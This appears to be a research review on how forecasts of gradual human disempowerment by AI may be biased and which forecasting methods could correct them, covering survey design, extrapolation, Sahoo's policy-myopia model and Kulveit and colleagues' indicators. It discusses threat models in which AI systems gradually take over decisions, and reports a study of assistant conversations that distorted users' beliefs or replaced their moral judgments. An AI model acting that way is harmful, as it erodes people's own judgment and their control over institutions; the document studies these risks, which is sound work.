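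Writing a better question is hard because permanent disempowerment may be difficult to observe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to regain it. This sensibly excludes temporary delegation. But two countries could look the same in 2040, with AI making most decisions in both, and only one would count if only its people had lost the ability to reverse the change. People might not find out which until they tried to reverse it. Small losses of control over military AI might likewise go unnoticed until people have given up their authority, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026).

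This is the easiest of the possible distortions to confirm, because anyone can read the questions and see which outcomes they leave out. The omission does not show that forecasters would give gradual disempowerment a low probability if asked about it directly. Andrew Critch, the one expert on record with a direct forecast, gave it a very high probability.

### Straight lines and no change

Suppose, for illustration, that AI makes 1% of a country's important decisions this year and 2% next year, and that the share keeps doubling each year. After six years the share is 64%, but a forecaster who extended the first two years in a straight line would expect 7%. A forecaster who underestimated growth as much as Wagenaar and Sagaria's formula implies with β at 0.2 would expect only 4%.

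The share can't double a seventh time, because it would exceed 100%. More realistically, growth would slow as the share approached that limit. If the odds doubled each year instead of the share, AI would make 39% of the decisions after six years and 91% after ten, so the straight-line forecast would still be far too low.

Researchers have found this bias in judgments about pollution, plant growth, economic growth and personal finance, although they still disagree about whether people actually assume growth is linear (Schonger and Sele, 2021). The bias has also affected forecasts about AI. AI models' scores on one benchmark rose from 0% in 2020 to only 5% in 2024, and many people concluded that meaningful progress was still years away (*The AI Risk Spectrum*, 2025).

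It is less clear that delegation to AI will grow exponentially. Companies may need to change their contracts, get approval from insurers or wait for managers to retire, any of which could make adoption steadier than the improvement in the technology. The share of decisions made by AI is also a crude measure of its influence. If AI chose every advertisement and people made every law, AI might make 99% of decisions and still have little power.

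More evidence supports forecasters who expect no change. The rule of predicting no change beat most individuals in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, and predictions of little economic change from AI have been right so far. But the rule fails on the rare question where something important changes, and the collapse of wages in Kulveit and colleagues' model would be such a case.

Trends can also slow down. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that extrapolation predicts plateaus no better than breakthroughs. Forecasters who replaced every straight line with an exponential curve would overestimate any process that was about to level off.

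### Policy myopia and other feedbacks

Climate scientists underestimated ice loss when their models left out poorly understood processes. Forecasts of AI-driven disempowerment may also leave out such processes, because the hypothesis depends on losses of human influence in the economy, politics and culture making each other worse. One specialist who answered the survey by Saeri and colleagues explicitly allowed for this, putting the chance of catastrophe at 10%, or 5% with practical precautions, on the grounds that low-cost controls seldom deal with failures that spread through a whole system.

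Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, proposes one such feedback. *Policy myopia* is the tendency to deal with visible crises before less visible structural risks. People usually see it as a reason why governments neglect a danger, but Sahoo argues that it could also cause the danger. The process has three parts:

- AI systems that select information to attract attention make short, emotional crises seem more urgent than slow problems.
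- Governments move money and experts from prevention to emergencies. They also hand more decisions to AI, because human deliberation seems slow, and officials gradually lose the ability to question what it recommends.
- The values that people built into the systems at the start become hard to change, because few people still have the skill or authority to change them.

Sahoo turns the second part into an equation:

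C(t + 1) = C(t) × (1 − δ × D(t) − α)

C is the human capacity to challenge AI decisions, and D is the share of decisions people have delegated. δ is the yearly loss of capacity if all decisions are delegated, which Sahoo sets at 8%, and α is a further 9% yearly loss that applies only when the capacity goes unused. If AI made half of the decisions and people never practised making them, capacity would fall by 13% a year (half of δ plus all of α), leaving 12% of it after 15 years.

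In Sahoo's simulations, capacity drops below the point of no return after 15 to 20 years, or after 8 to 50 years with other values for the two losses. The equation has no term for people rebuilding lost capacity, so capacity can only fall or stay the same. The decline is therefore an assumption, and changing the values changes only its speed. Sahoo nonetheless treats the fact that every version reaches the point of no return as evidence that the result is robust.

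Sahoo's historical evidence is weak too. Sahoo reports that American federal spending on prevention, adjusted for inflation, fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, and from about 86% to 52% of all federal spending. The percentages can't be right, because the federal budget in 2007 was in the trillions. They may be prevention's share of prevention and emergency spending combined. Even if the dollar figures are correct, most of this period came before governments could delegate much to AI. Sahoo acknowledges that the case covers a single country and that the model can't represent sudden political change. Policy myopia is a plausible reason to expect more disempowerment than a simple forecast predicts, but we don't know how much more.

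### Would people adapt or reverse course?

Forecasters may also leave out feedbacks that would protect human influence. *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (Schubert, 2016) argues that people often predict disasters because they underestimate how hard others will work to prevent them. One example is the Y2K computer bug, which programmers fixed before it could do much damage. Extending a trend is easier than working out how people will respond to it. Readers also mistake warnings, which describe what will happen if nobody acts, for forecasts of what will happen.

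This would make forecasts too high. But Schubert selected his examples, and readers replied with counterexamples such as the First World War and the 2008 financial crisis. A fair test would need a representative list of past warnings, including ones that people ignored.

*Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* uses nuclear power as another historical example. Someone in 1978 who learned that the United States would build no new nuclear plants until 2023 might have imagined that a war, an economic collapse or a police state was the cause. None of those happened, and the essay attributes the halt to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. If ordinary regulation could hold back a technology that people expected to become a major source of energy, it might also slow the spread of AI.

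*My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (Barnett, 2023) criticised stories about AI that assume an "inattentive humanity". Politicians had already held hearings and a summit on AI safety, and President Biden had signed an executive order, while AI had very little economic effect. Barnett therefore expected governments to regulate AI without much further prompting. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, so early attention did not guarantee lasting rules. Barnett also thought governments might not, by default, solve one slow problem, the possible long-term drift of AI systems' values.

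Jedlička offers historical evidence that people resist disruptive technology, including the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812. The direct effect of such resistance was often short-lived, but the workers AI threatens are often highly skilled and may be better at organising. Film and television writers have already gone on strike to demand rules on AI. The European Union, China and the United States may also adopt AI at different speeds, which would make a worldwide loss of influence less likely than a loss in one country. But Jedlička also expects people whose jobs depend on the AI industry to mobilise to defend it.

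Schubert lists conditions under which people are more likely to let a disaster happen, and some appear to apply to gradual disempowerment. One is that the danger is hard to observe, which is true here because there is no agreed measure of human influence. Another is that the danger attracts less attention than more immediate concerns, which seems likely for a slow loss of influence but not for job losses. A third is that conflict or free-riding hinders prevention, which Kulveit and colleagues expect when companies and countries compete. It is uncertain whether the remaining conditions apply, namely that the disaster comes too fast or is technically harder to prevent than people thought.

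Past success in preventing disasters is weaker evidence that people will prevent gradual disempowerment than it would be for a visible danger such as Y2K. Schubert also suspects that people don't distinguish enough between dangers that others will act on and those they won't. Someone who assumes a typical level of resistance to every danger could therefore be too pessimistic about a sudden AI disaster and too optimistic about gradual disempowerment.

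### One path or many

Forecasters often estimate the risk from AI by multiplying the probabilities of several premises, which can easily give a result that is too low. If a forecaster assigns 80% to each of six premises, the product is 26%, but if the right figure for each is 90%, the product should be 53%. An error of 10 points per premise, which would hardly be noticeable in any single answer, roughly halves the result.

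A bigger problem for forecasts of gradual disempowerment is that Carlsmith's premises leave out a slow loss of influence to obedient AI systems. Even if multiplying the premises' probabilities gave a correct result, it would cover only one path to disempowerment. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* contrasts Carlsmith's approach with that of the AI researcher Nate Soares, who lists many conditions, any one of which could cause a catastrophe.

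*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* suggests that listing paths can make an estimate too high in much the same way. Suppose a forecaster thinks of ten independent paths and gives each a 5% chance because going lower seems rash. The chance that at least one occurs is then about 40%, but if each path really has a 1% chance, it should be about 10%. So the direction of the error depends on how the forecaster divides up the problem. Existing estimates that multiply premises mostly cover the path Carlsmith describes, so they probably leave out some of the risk of gradual disempowerment.

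### Getting used to delegation

People who hand over decisions to AI one at a time may come to see each new level of delegation as normal. They would then compare the present with the last few years and overlook the total change. In an annual survey, experts could keep rating human influence at 70 out of 100 while that influence declined.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's AI assistant, Claude, for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgments or lead the user to act against their own values. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

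But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Users gave those cases a thumbs-up more often than average. Some people sent messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Satisfaction at the time is therefore poor evidence that someone is still making their own decisions.

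Sharma and colleagues caution that a change in who gave feedback may explain the increase. They also studied single conversations, which show little about people's influence over companies or governments. Losing a skill also doesn't always mean losing power. Drivers who rely on GPS can no longer navigate by the stars, but they still choose where to go.

We also don't know how much shifting baselines affect stated probabilities. The Twitter study of unusual temperatures measured what people found worth mentioning, not the probabilities they assigned to events. Experts noticed when American democracy declined quickly and lowered their ratings within months, so they may also notice if AI reduces human influence quickly.

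### Pessimism, vivid stories and market prices

Political scientists overestimated the probability of bad events for American democracy by about a factor of two. If AI researchers are similarly pessimistic, their forecasts of disempowerment will be too high. But among those political scientists, specialists in American politics were the least pessimistic, and nuclear specialists were less alarmed about proliferation than non-specialists. So the evidence doesn't show that people generally exaggerate the dangers they study.

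Selection bias is a better reason to be cautious about forecasts from AI specialists, since people who worry about AI are more likely to study its risks. But AI experts came closer than superforecasters to predicting AI's progress. That is a reason not to dismiss their higher estimates as pessimism, though it doesn't show that they are right about AI's effects on society.

Vivid scenarios could raise forecasts of disempowerment because, as Vision of Earth's *Know yourself* explains, people tend to find a detailed story more likely even though each added detail makes it less likely. But *Cognitive biases contributing to AI x-risk* acknowledges that many experiments on cognitive biases have failed to replicate. This bias would also probably raise forecasts of a robot uprising more than forecasts of slow institutional change. It could even lower forecasts of slow change if vivid disasters draw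 attention away from gradual ones.

Prediction markets tend to overprice unlikely long-term events, but this hardly matters here because most published forecasts of AI risk come from surveys, where no money is at stake.

### Ranking the distortions

The distortions below are ranked by how confident we can be that each one affects current forecasts of gradual disempowerment in the direction shown. They are not ranked by size, because no study has measured it. Straight-line thinking ranks second because the evidence from other subjects and from AI benchmarks is strong, even though nobody has shown that delegation to AI will grow exponentially. Omitting feedbacks ranks near the bottom because the resulting error, though possibly very large, could go in either direction.

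| Rank | Distortion | Effect on the estimate | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Questions that demand a datable event | Leave out much of the risk | High |
| 2 | Extending growth in a straight line | Too low if delegation accelerates | Medium |
| 3 | Multiplying premises along one path | Too low where forecasters use this method | Medium |
| 4 | Trusting that little will change | Too low if AI transforms the economy | Low to medium |
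| 5 | Relying on specialists who are already worried | Too high | Low to medium |
| 6 | Getting used to delegation | Too low | Low |
| 7 | Underestimating adaptation and resistance | Too high | Low |
| 8 | Leaving out feedbacks in general | Unclear | Low |
| 9 | Believing vivid scenarios | Too high, mainly for sudden disasters | Low |
| 10 | Overpricing unlikely outcomes in markets | Too high, but hardly relevant to surveys | Very low |

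## Which corrective methods have worked

Combining forecasts in better ways has improved accuracy, mostly on questions that resolved within a few years or whose answers were already known. Showing home buyers each house's flood risk changed which houses they bid on. There is much less evidence that any method improves forecasts of harms decades away, because few such forecasts are old enough to score.

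### Averaging forecasts and correcting past bias

The simplest remedy is to average many people's forecasts. If forecasters have much the same information and make random errors, the errors partly cancel. But Tetlock and colleagues point out that simple averaging is not the best method when each forecaster knows something different. Suppose two forecasters start from a 10% chance, and each learns of a different, independent warning sign that raises it to 31%. Their average is 31%, but someone who knew about both signs would say 64%. Evidence about a diffuse risk is often scattered among specialists, so their average could be too low even if each reasons well.

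Little tested averaging and a further correction, recalibration, on the 69 events that Bright Line Watch's experts had forecast. Individual forecasts had an average squared error of 0.20, and taking the median forecast for each event lowered the error to 0.17. To recalibrate, Little fitted a curve showing how often events had happened at each stated probability, then replaced each forecast with the frequency on the curve. Recalibration alone lowered the error of individual forecasts to 0.14, and recalibrating the median forecasts lowered the error to 0.10.

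The curve hardly changed forecasts near 100% but greatly lowered many in the middle. In November 2024, the median expert gave a 70% chance that Donald Trump would create a board to review generals and recommend removals. Recalibration lowered this to 41%. The chance that the Senate would lose its parliamentarian, who advises on its rules, by June 2025 fell from 50% to 14%.

The gain may be smaller on new questions, because Little reports no test of the curve on events that weren't used to fit it. Most of the questions also covered months or a few years, not decades.

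A correction fitted to one subject can make forecasts worse on another where forecasters make the opposite error. If an event has a 70% chance of happening and experts say 50%, Little's curve would lower their forecast to 14% and worsen their expected Brier score from 0.25 to 0.52. This is a real danger with AI. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, experts gave an average probability of only 25% to four AI results that all happened, so a curve fitted to those questions would raise their forecasts. There are no past outcomes for gradual disempowerment, so we can't know whether a correction should raise or lower those forecasts.

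### Giving more weight to experts who know what they don't know

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that tests experts before relying on them. Experts give three values for each unknown quantity: a low value that they think the true answer has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value, and a high value that they think it has a 5% chance of exceeding. They do the same for about ten calibration questions from their field, whose answers the researchers know or will soon learn.

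If an expert is well calibrated, 5% of the true answers should fall below the low value, 45% between the low and middle values, 45% between the middle and high values, and 5% above the high value. The method measures how far the expert's results differ from this pattern:

I = sum of s × ln(s / p)

where s is the share of answers that fell in each band and p is the share that should have. Multiplying I by twice the number of questions gives a statistic for testing how likely a well-calibrated expert would be to do this badly by chance. That probability is the expert's accuracy score.

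For example, an expert whose ranges contain all ten true answers, five above the middle values and five below, scores 0.55. If six of the ten answers fall outside the ranges, three above and three below, and the other four are split evenly around the middle values, the score is about 0.002. Experts also earn more weight for narrower ranges, but Nane and Cooke (2024) explain in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data* that narrowness differs much less between experts than accuracy does.

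In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) tested the method on 49 studies with 530 experts. They calculated weights from 80% of each study's calibration questions and tested them on the rest. The weighted combination did better than an equally weighted one in 42 studies. However, the gain came from narrower ranges, and calibration became slightly worse, so the method may not suit anyone who mainly wants to avoid missing an extreme outcome.

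They also compared the combined forecasts with the common practice of averaging experts' best guesses. The average guess had errors 1.65 times as large as the weighted combination's, so the weighted combination reduced errors by about 39%. Combining the experts' full ranges with equal weights reduced them by about 32%. Most of the gain therefore came from asking experts how unsure they were, and only a little from working out which experts to trust.

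One question from a food safety study shows why this helps. It asked 48 experts how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The answer was 200. The experts' best guesses averaged 533 because a few were very high, while the medians of both combined distributions were close to 200. Cooke (2026) later warned in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* that such very large errors are common enough that averages may not converge.

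Averaging the ends of the ranges is also a mistake. If one expert expects between 0 and 1 metre of sea-level rise and another between 10 and 11, averaging the ends gives 5 to 6 metres, which both consider very unlikely. Combining their distributions keeps both possibilities.

### Ice sheets to 2100 and beyond

Researchers have seriously applied Cooke's method to at least one slow risk. *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2019) reports how much 22 experts, surveyed at two workshops in 2018, expected the ice sheets to add to sea level. The experts gave estimates for 2050, 2100, 2200 and 2300 under 2°C and 5°C of warming. They also answered 16 calibration questions.

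With 5°C of warming, the weighted panel expected the ice sheets to add 51 centimetres to sea level by 2100, with a 5% chance of more than 178. The panel's likely range was 22 to 112 centimetres, compared with 6 to 35 in the IPCC's 2013 report for similar warming. The experts could assign probabilities to poorly understood ice movement, which earlier IPCC projections had partly left out.

Bamber and colleagues also asked whether extreme losses tend to happen together. If two independent processes each have a 5% chance of being extreme, the chance that both are extreme is 0.25%. If one being extreme raises the other's chance to 50%, the chance of both is 2.5%, ten times as high. Allowing for such links raised the sea-level estimates by roughly 15%. A reanalysis by Kurowicka, Aspinall and Cooke (2024), in *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks*,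 also found that these links make very large rises more likely.

Nobody knows yet whether the panel was right. *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* warns that experts are difficult to calibrate on phenomena no one has observed. An expert may judge recent glacier data well and still know little about how an ice sheet collapses.

Weighting also can't correct an error that almost everyone makes. In Nane and Cooke's analysis of the ice sheet study, the true answer to one calibration question was at or above the top of 18 of 20 experts' ranges. Differences between questions explained 55% of the variation in where the true answers fell within the experts' distributions, while differences between experts explained less than 2%.

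### Restating a risk and redrawing a trend

Stating a yearly flood risk as a risk over 30 years means readers don't have to compound it themselves, which people tend to do badly. But the 30-year figure depends on the yearly figure being accurate and the risk staying constant. In the 25-year study of national borders, compounding greatly overstated the long-range risk, so a forecasting website that compounded yearly risks automatically could make some long-range forecasts worse.

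There is more evidence on redrawing slow trends as yes-or-no events. In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (Liu and colleagues, 2025), participants saw a chart showing either a fictional town's winter temperatures or whether its lake froze each year. The researchers matched the strength of the trend in the two charts. People who saw the lake chart rated climate change's effect on the town 0.4 standard deviations higher, so a typical person in that group gave a higher rating than about two-thirds of the temperature group.

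The researchers' post *Informing the Boiling Frog* reports that the result held with real lake data, and describes an experiment with about 400 people meant to explain the effect. People who saw yes-or-no charts were more likely to think there had been a sudden shift, and agreed more about when it happened. The researchers call this an "illusion" because the underlying trend was gradual.

These charts therefore make a slow trend more noticeable, but may not make people's beliefs about it more accurate. Participants who saw the lake chart perceived a larger temperature change than those who saw the temperatures. Someone who already overestimated the change would probably become less accurate after seeing such a chart. The experiments also did not ask participants for probabilities of future harm.

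### Flood scores for home buyers

The largest trial took place on the American property website Redfin in late 2020. Fairweather, Kahn and colleagues (2024), in *Expecting Climate Change*, studied 17.5 million users whom Redfin had randomly split into two groups. One group saw each home's flood score, from 1 to 10, and its chance of flooding within 30 years. The other saw the same listings without this information. The scores came from First Street, an organisation that models current flood risk and how climate change will alter it.

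The information had the greatest effect on people who had been looking at high-risk homes. After two months, they were viewing homes with 12% less flood risk than comparable users in the other group, and they bid on homes with flood scores about 57% lower. They accepted less convenient neighbourhoods but kept looking at homes of similar price and size. Users in Republican and Democratic counties responded similarly.

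The response was strongest for homes that First Street rated high-risk but federal flood maps did not. That suggests many buyers had lacked information, so at least part of the overvaluation of flood-prone homes seems to come from neglect of the risk. It can't all come from buyers expecting insurers or taxpayers to pay, because the scores contained no information about either.

High-risk homes also sold for about $7,000 (1.7%) less if every Redfin user who viewed them could see the scores than if none could. These users made up 8% of the market, so Fairweather and colleagues calculate that showing the scores to all buyers could lower prices by around 21%, or $85,000.

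That $85,000 figure is probably too high. The average cost of flood damage under the federal insurance programme was about $66,000. Even with a 4% chance of such a flood every year, the expected damage over 30 years is worth only about $52,000 today at a 3% discount rate. If prices really fell that much, many buyers would be overreacting. The trial measured bids and prices rather than beliefs, so it doesn't show whether the scores made buyers' estimates of flood risk accurate.

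We also can't tell how much of the effect came from the 30-year probability, because users saw it together with the score. Homeowners may be harder to persuade than buyers, because they have a reason to reject bad news about a home they already own. Fairweather and colleagues cite a survey experiment by Conell-Price and Mulder in which owners who had underestimated their flood risk did not change their minds after learning First Street's estimate.

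### Why Zillow removed its scores

Sellers may oppose risk disclosure because it works. The property website Zillow added First Street's climate scores to its listings in September 2024 and removed them in November 2025, after a complaint from CRMLS, a Californian service through which estate agents share listings. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *Zillow Removes Climate Risk Scores From Home Listings* reports that agents had complained about lost sales and that homeowners could not challenge the scores. The change affected more than a million listings.

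Zillow says buyers can still follow a link to the scores on First Street's website and see flood risk on its map. But Redfin's trial showed the effect of information on the listing itself, so a link may not have the same effect.

CRMLS objected to high flood probabilities for homes that had not flooded for decades, according to RISMedia (2025). It accepted the 1-to-10 scores because they did not state a probability. But decades without a flood are weak evidence against a high probability. A house with a 2% yearly risk has about a 45% chance of flooding within 30 years and about the same chance of going 40 years without a flood. First Street's model could still be wrong about particular homes, and a public process for correcting errors would address the owners' complaint better than hiding the probabilities.

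### Small probabilities and forecasts that nobody can score yet

Most people treat a tiny chance as zero until someone asks them about it, and then exaggerate it, according to *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, a post about the Forecasting Research Institute's plans after its 2022 tournament. The institute wanted to develop and test better ways of asking about very small probabilities. A scale with more small values is an obvious first step, since in the 25-year study a forecaster who thought an event had a 4% chance had to enter zero.

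Logarithmic scores also penalize forecasters more heavily than Brier scores do for putting a rare harm too close to zero. But neither score alone shows that a forecaster's probabilities are reliable. Nane and Cooke describe two forecasters who each make 1,000 rain forecasts, spread evenly from 5% to 95%. The first is perfectly calibrated. The second is badly calibrated, because it rains on only 1% of the days with a forecast below 50% and on 99% of the others. Yet the second gets better Brier and logarithmic scores, because those forecasts separate wet and dry days almost perfectly. Anyone who took the second forecaster's 45% literally would greatly overestimate the chance of rain, so researchers should report calibration separately.

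Some forecasting websites have also adjusted their scores in ways that reward dishonesty. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) proves this for a Brier score adjusted for how long people take part. Suppose a question about whether a leader will resign is open for 100 days, but the leader resigns on day 10. Anyone who forecast throughout those ten days gets full participation credit instead of 10%. Forecasters can therefore improve their expected score by exaggerating the chance of an early resignation. This is a particular problem for risks that are hard to time, where an event could settle the question at any moment.

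For questions that will not resolve for decades, researchers can reward people for predicting each other's forecasts, as the 2022 tournament did. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested this idea in *Reciprocal Scoring*, using questions whose answers they could check. In *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), 1,284 people completed ten forecasting tasks with one of three kinds of incentive. People rewarded for predicting others' forecasts were about as accurate as those rewarded for predicting the outcome, and both groups were more accurate than people who received neither reward. The two rewarded groups also spent about the same time on the questions and consulted about as many sources.

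But according to that review, the trial's design differed from reciprocal scoring as its inventors define it. In another study, two teams of experienced forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how policies would affect deaths from COVID-19, but nobody could check the estimates because the true effects were unobservable.

The method also discourages people from revealing an unusual insight. Someone who thinks a risk is 10% but expects everyone else to say 1% will earn more by saying 1%. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend such methods for long-range questions but accept that the gains might be modest and limited to the next one to five years.

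### Early indicators of lost influence

Forecasters can begin to test their long-range forecasts before 2100 if they can agree on what should happen earlier. A *conditional forecast* gives the probability of one event assuming that another has happened. Suppose a panel sees a 30% chance that AI will make most major corporate decisions by 2032. The panel puts the chance of permanent disempowerment by 2060 at 20% if that happens and 2% if it doesn't. The total risk is 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 2%, or 7.4%.

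In 2032, we could score the 30% forecast and would know whether the panel's estimate should become 20% or 2%. We still couldn't check whether 20% and 2% were accurate. The difference between them also doesn't show that corporate decisions cause disempowerment, since rapid AI progress could lead to both.

Tetlock and colleagues propose that people with opposing views agree in advance on which near-term results would change their minds, and keep public scorecards so that they have to honour this. In the 2023 study of disagreement about AI risk, even one of the best test questions would have narrowed the gap between a typical pair only slightly. Better questions may need to be about the loss of influence itself. Kulveit and colleagues propose several measures of it, and the last column of the table gives a harmless reason why each measure might change.

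| Area | Proposed measure | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | AI's share of GDP, counted separately from labour and capital | People may simply be buying more AI services |
| Economy | Major corporate decisions made mainly by AI | Managers may still set the goals |
| Economy | Spending by AI systems without supervision | Most of it may be routine purchases |
| Culture | Share of popular content that people create | Artists may be directing AI tools |
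| Culture | Number and depth of people's relationships with AI | AI may be supplementing human friendships |
| Politics | Complexity of legislation | New technologies may need detailed rules |
| Politics | AI's role in courts, policymaking and security forces | Officials may still be able to overrule it |

Kulveit and colleagues also want researchers to track how influence in one area turns into influence in another, for example when AI takes part in lobbying or financial regulation. A rise in automated lobbying might matter more than an equal rise in automated bookkeeping because it could weaken the rules that protect people's influence. They don't specify the level at which any measure becomes dangerous.

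These proposals don't show that any measure predicts a loss of influence. Researchers could start testing the measures on historical cases. Kulveit and colleagues suggest studying earlier technological changes, which might show whether each measure moved before a group lost power or only afterwards.

### Interest payments and climate stress tests

Paying interest on the money that traders commit to long-dated contracts would remove one reason for overpricing unlikely events. If a ten-year contract trades at 8 cents when the event's true chance is 2%, betting against the event has an expected return of about 0.6% a year on the 92-cent stake. Paying 4% interest on that stake would raise the expected return to about 4.5% a year, which would give traders a reason to push the price down.

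However, interest on large balances did not remove the bias in Intrade's prices. A market on gradual disempowerment would still need a clear way to decide which bets had won.

Climate stress tests address the short horizons of banks and insurers. A central bank describes possible futures, and financial firms calculate what they would lose in each. In 2021, the Bank of England ran a test with three 30-year scenarios. These tests make firms examine harms that their usual plans leave out.

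A stress test estimates what would happen under certain assumptions, not how likely those assumptions are to hold. A bank could calculate its losses from severe warming perfectly and still put the probability of that warming far too low. To find out whether stress tests change behaviour, researchers could compare later lending by firms that took part with lending by similar firms that did not. To find out whether the tests improve forecasts, they would also need to ask the firms for probabilities before and afterwards.

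### What forecasters could use for AI now

The table sorts the methods by how well they have worked so far. "Shown to work" means that a method improved accuracy or changed decisions in a substantial test, though not necessarily one about gradual disempowerment.

| Method | Evidence | Tested on slow risks? | Use for AI disempowerment now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combining many forecasts | Shown to work | Mostly short-range | Yes, while keeping the full range of views |
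| Cooke's weighting | Shown to work | Used for ice sheets, but not yet scored | Yes, for measurable indicators |
| Flood scores on listings | Shown to change bids and prices | Partly, as scores include future climate | No, because no agreed risk score exists |
| Recalibration | Promising | No | No, because there are no past outcomes |
| Restating risk over 30 years | Promising | Only together with flood scores | Yes, but without assuming a constant risk |
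| Yes-or-no charts | Promising for attention | Yes, but not for accuracy | With care, as they can exaggerate sudden change |
| Rewards for predicting others | Promising | Used, but not yet scored | Yes, alongside people's own forecasts |
| Finer scales and logarithmic scores | Untested as a remedy | No | Yes, at little cost |
| Indicators and conditional questions | Untested | No | Yes |
| Interest on market positions | Untested at ten years | No | Of little use without a clear way to settle bets |
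| Stress tests | Untested as a remedy for forecasts | Used for 30-year scenarios | Yes, for planning |

Researchers could ask a panel of forecasters about gradual disempowerment directly, with a question that doesn't require deaths or an attack. Panel members could give separate probabilities for 2030, 2040 and 2060 to show whether they expect the risk to rise or fall. They could also give full ranges for near-term indicators, such as labour's share of income in 2028, and answer calibration questions about recent changes in employment and AI use. Within a few years, researchers would learn whose ranges to trust on those indicators, but not whether the same people were right about 2060.

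The panel could also estimate, as the ice sheet experts did, how closely the worst outcomes are linked. If losses of influence in the economy, culture and politics reinforce each other, as Kulveit and colleagues expect, treating the three as independent would greatly understate the chance of losing influence in all of them. Members who expect political resistance to break these links could give lower figures, and the panel could then measure the disagreement.

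Governments could adapt stress tests by asking their finance ministries to estimate tax revenue if labour's share of income fell from 60% to 30%. The estimate could show how much a state would still depend on its citizens' work, though it would not show how likely such a fall is.

Some of the indicators need new data. Statistical agencies already publish labour's share of income, but someone would have to survey companies to learn how many major decisions AI makes. Starting soon would help, even if the first measurements are crude. If people gradually get used to delegating, later forecasters could measure the change against a record from 2026 instead of relying on what they remember as normal.
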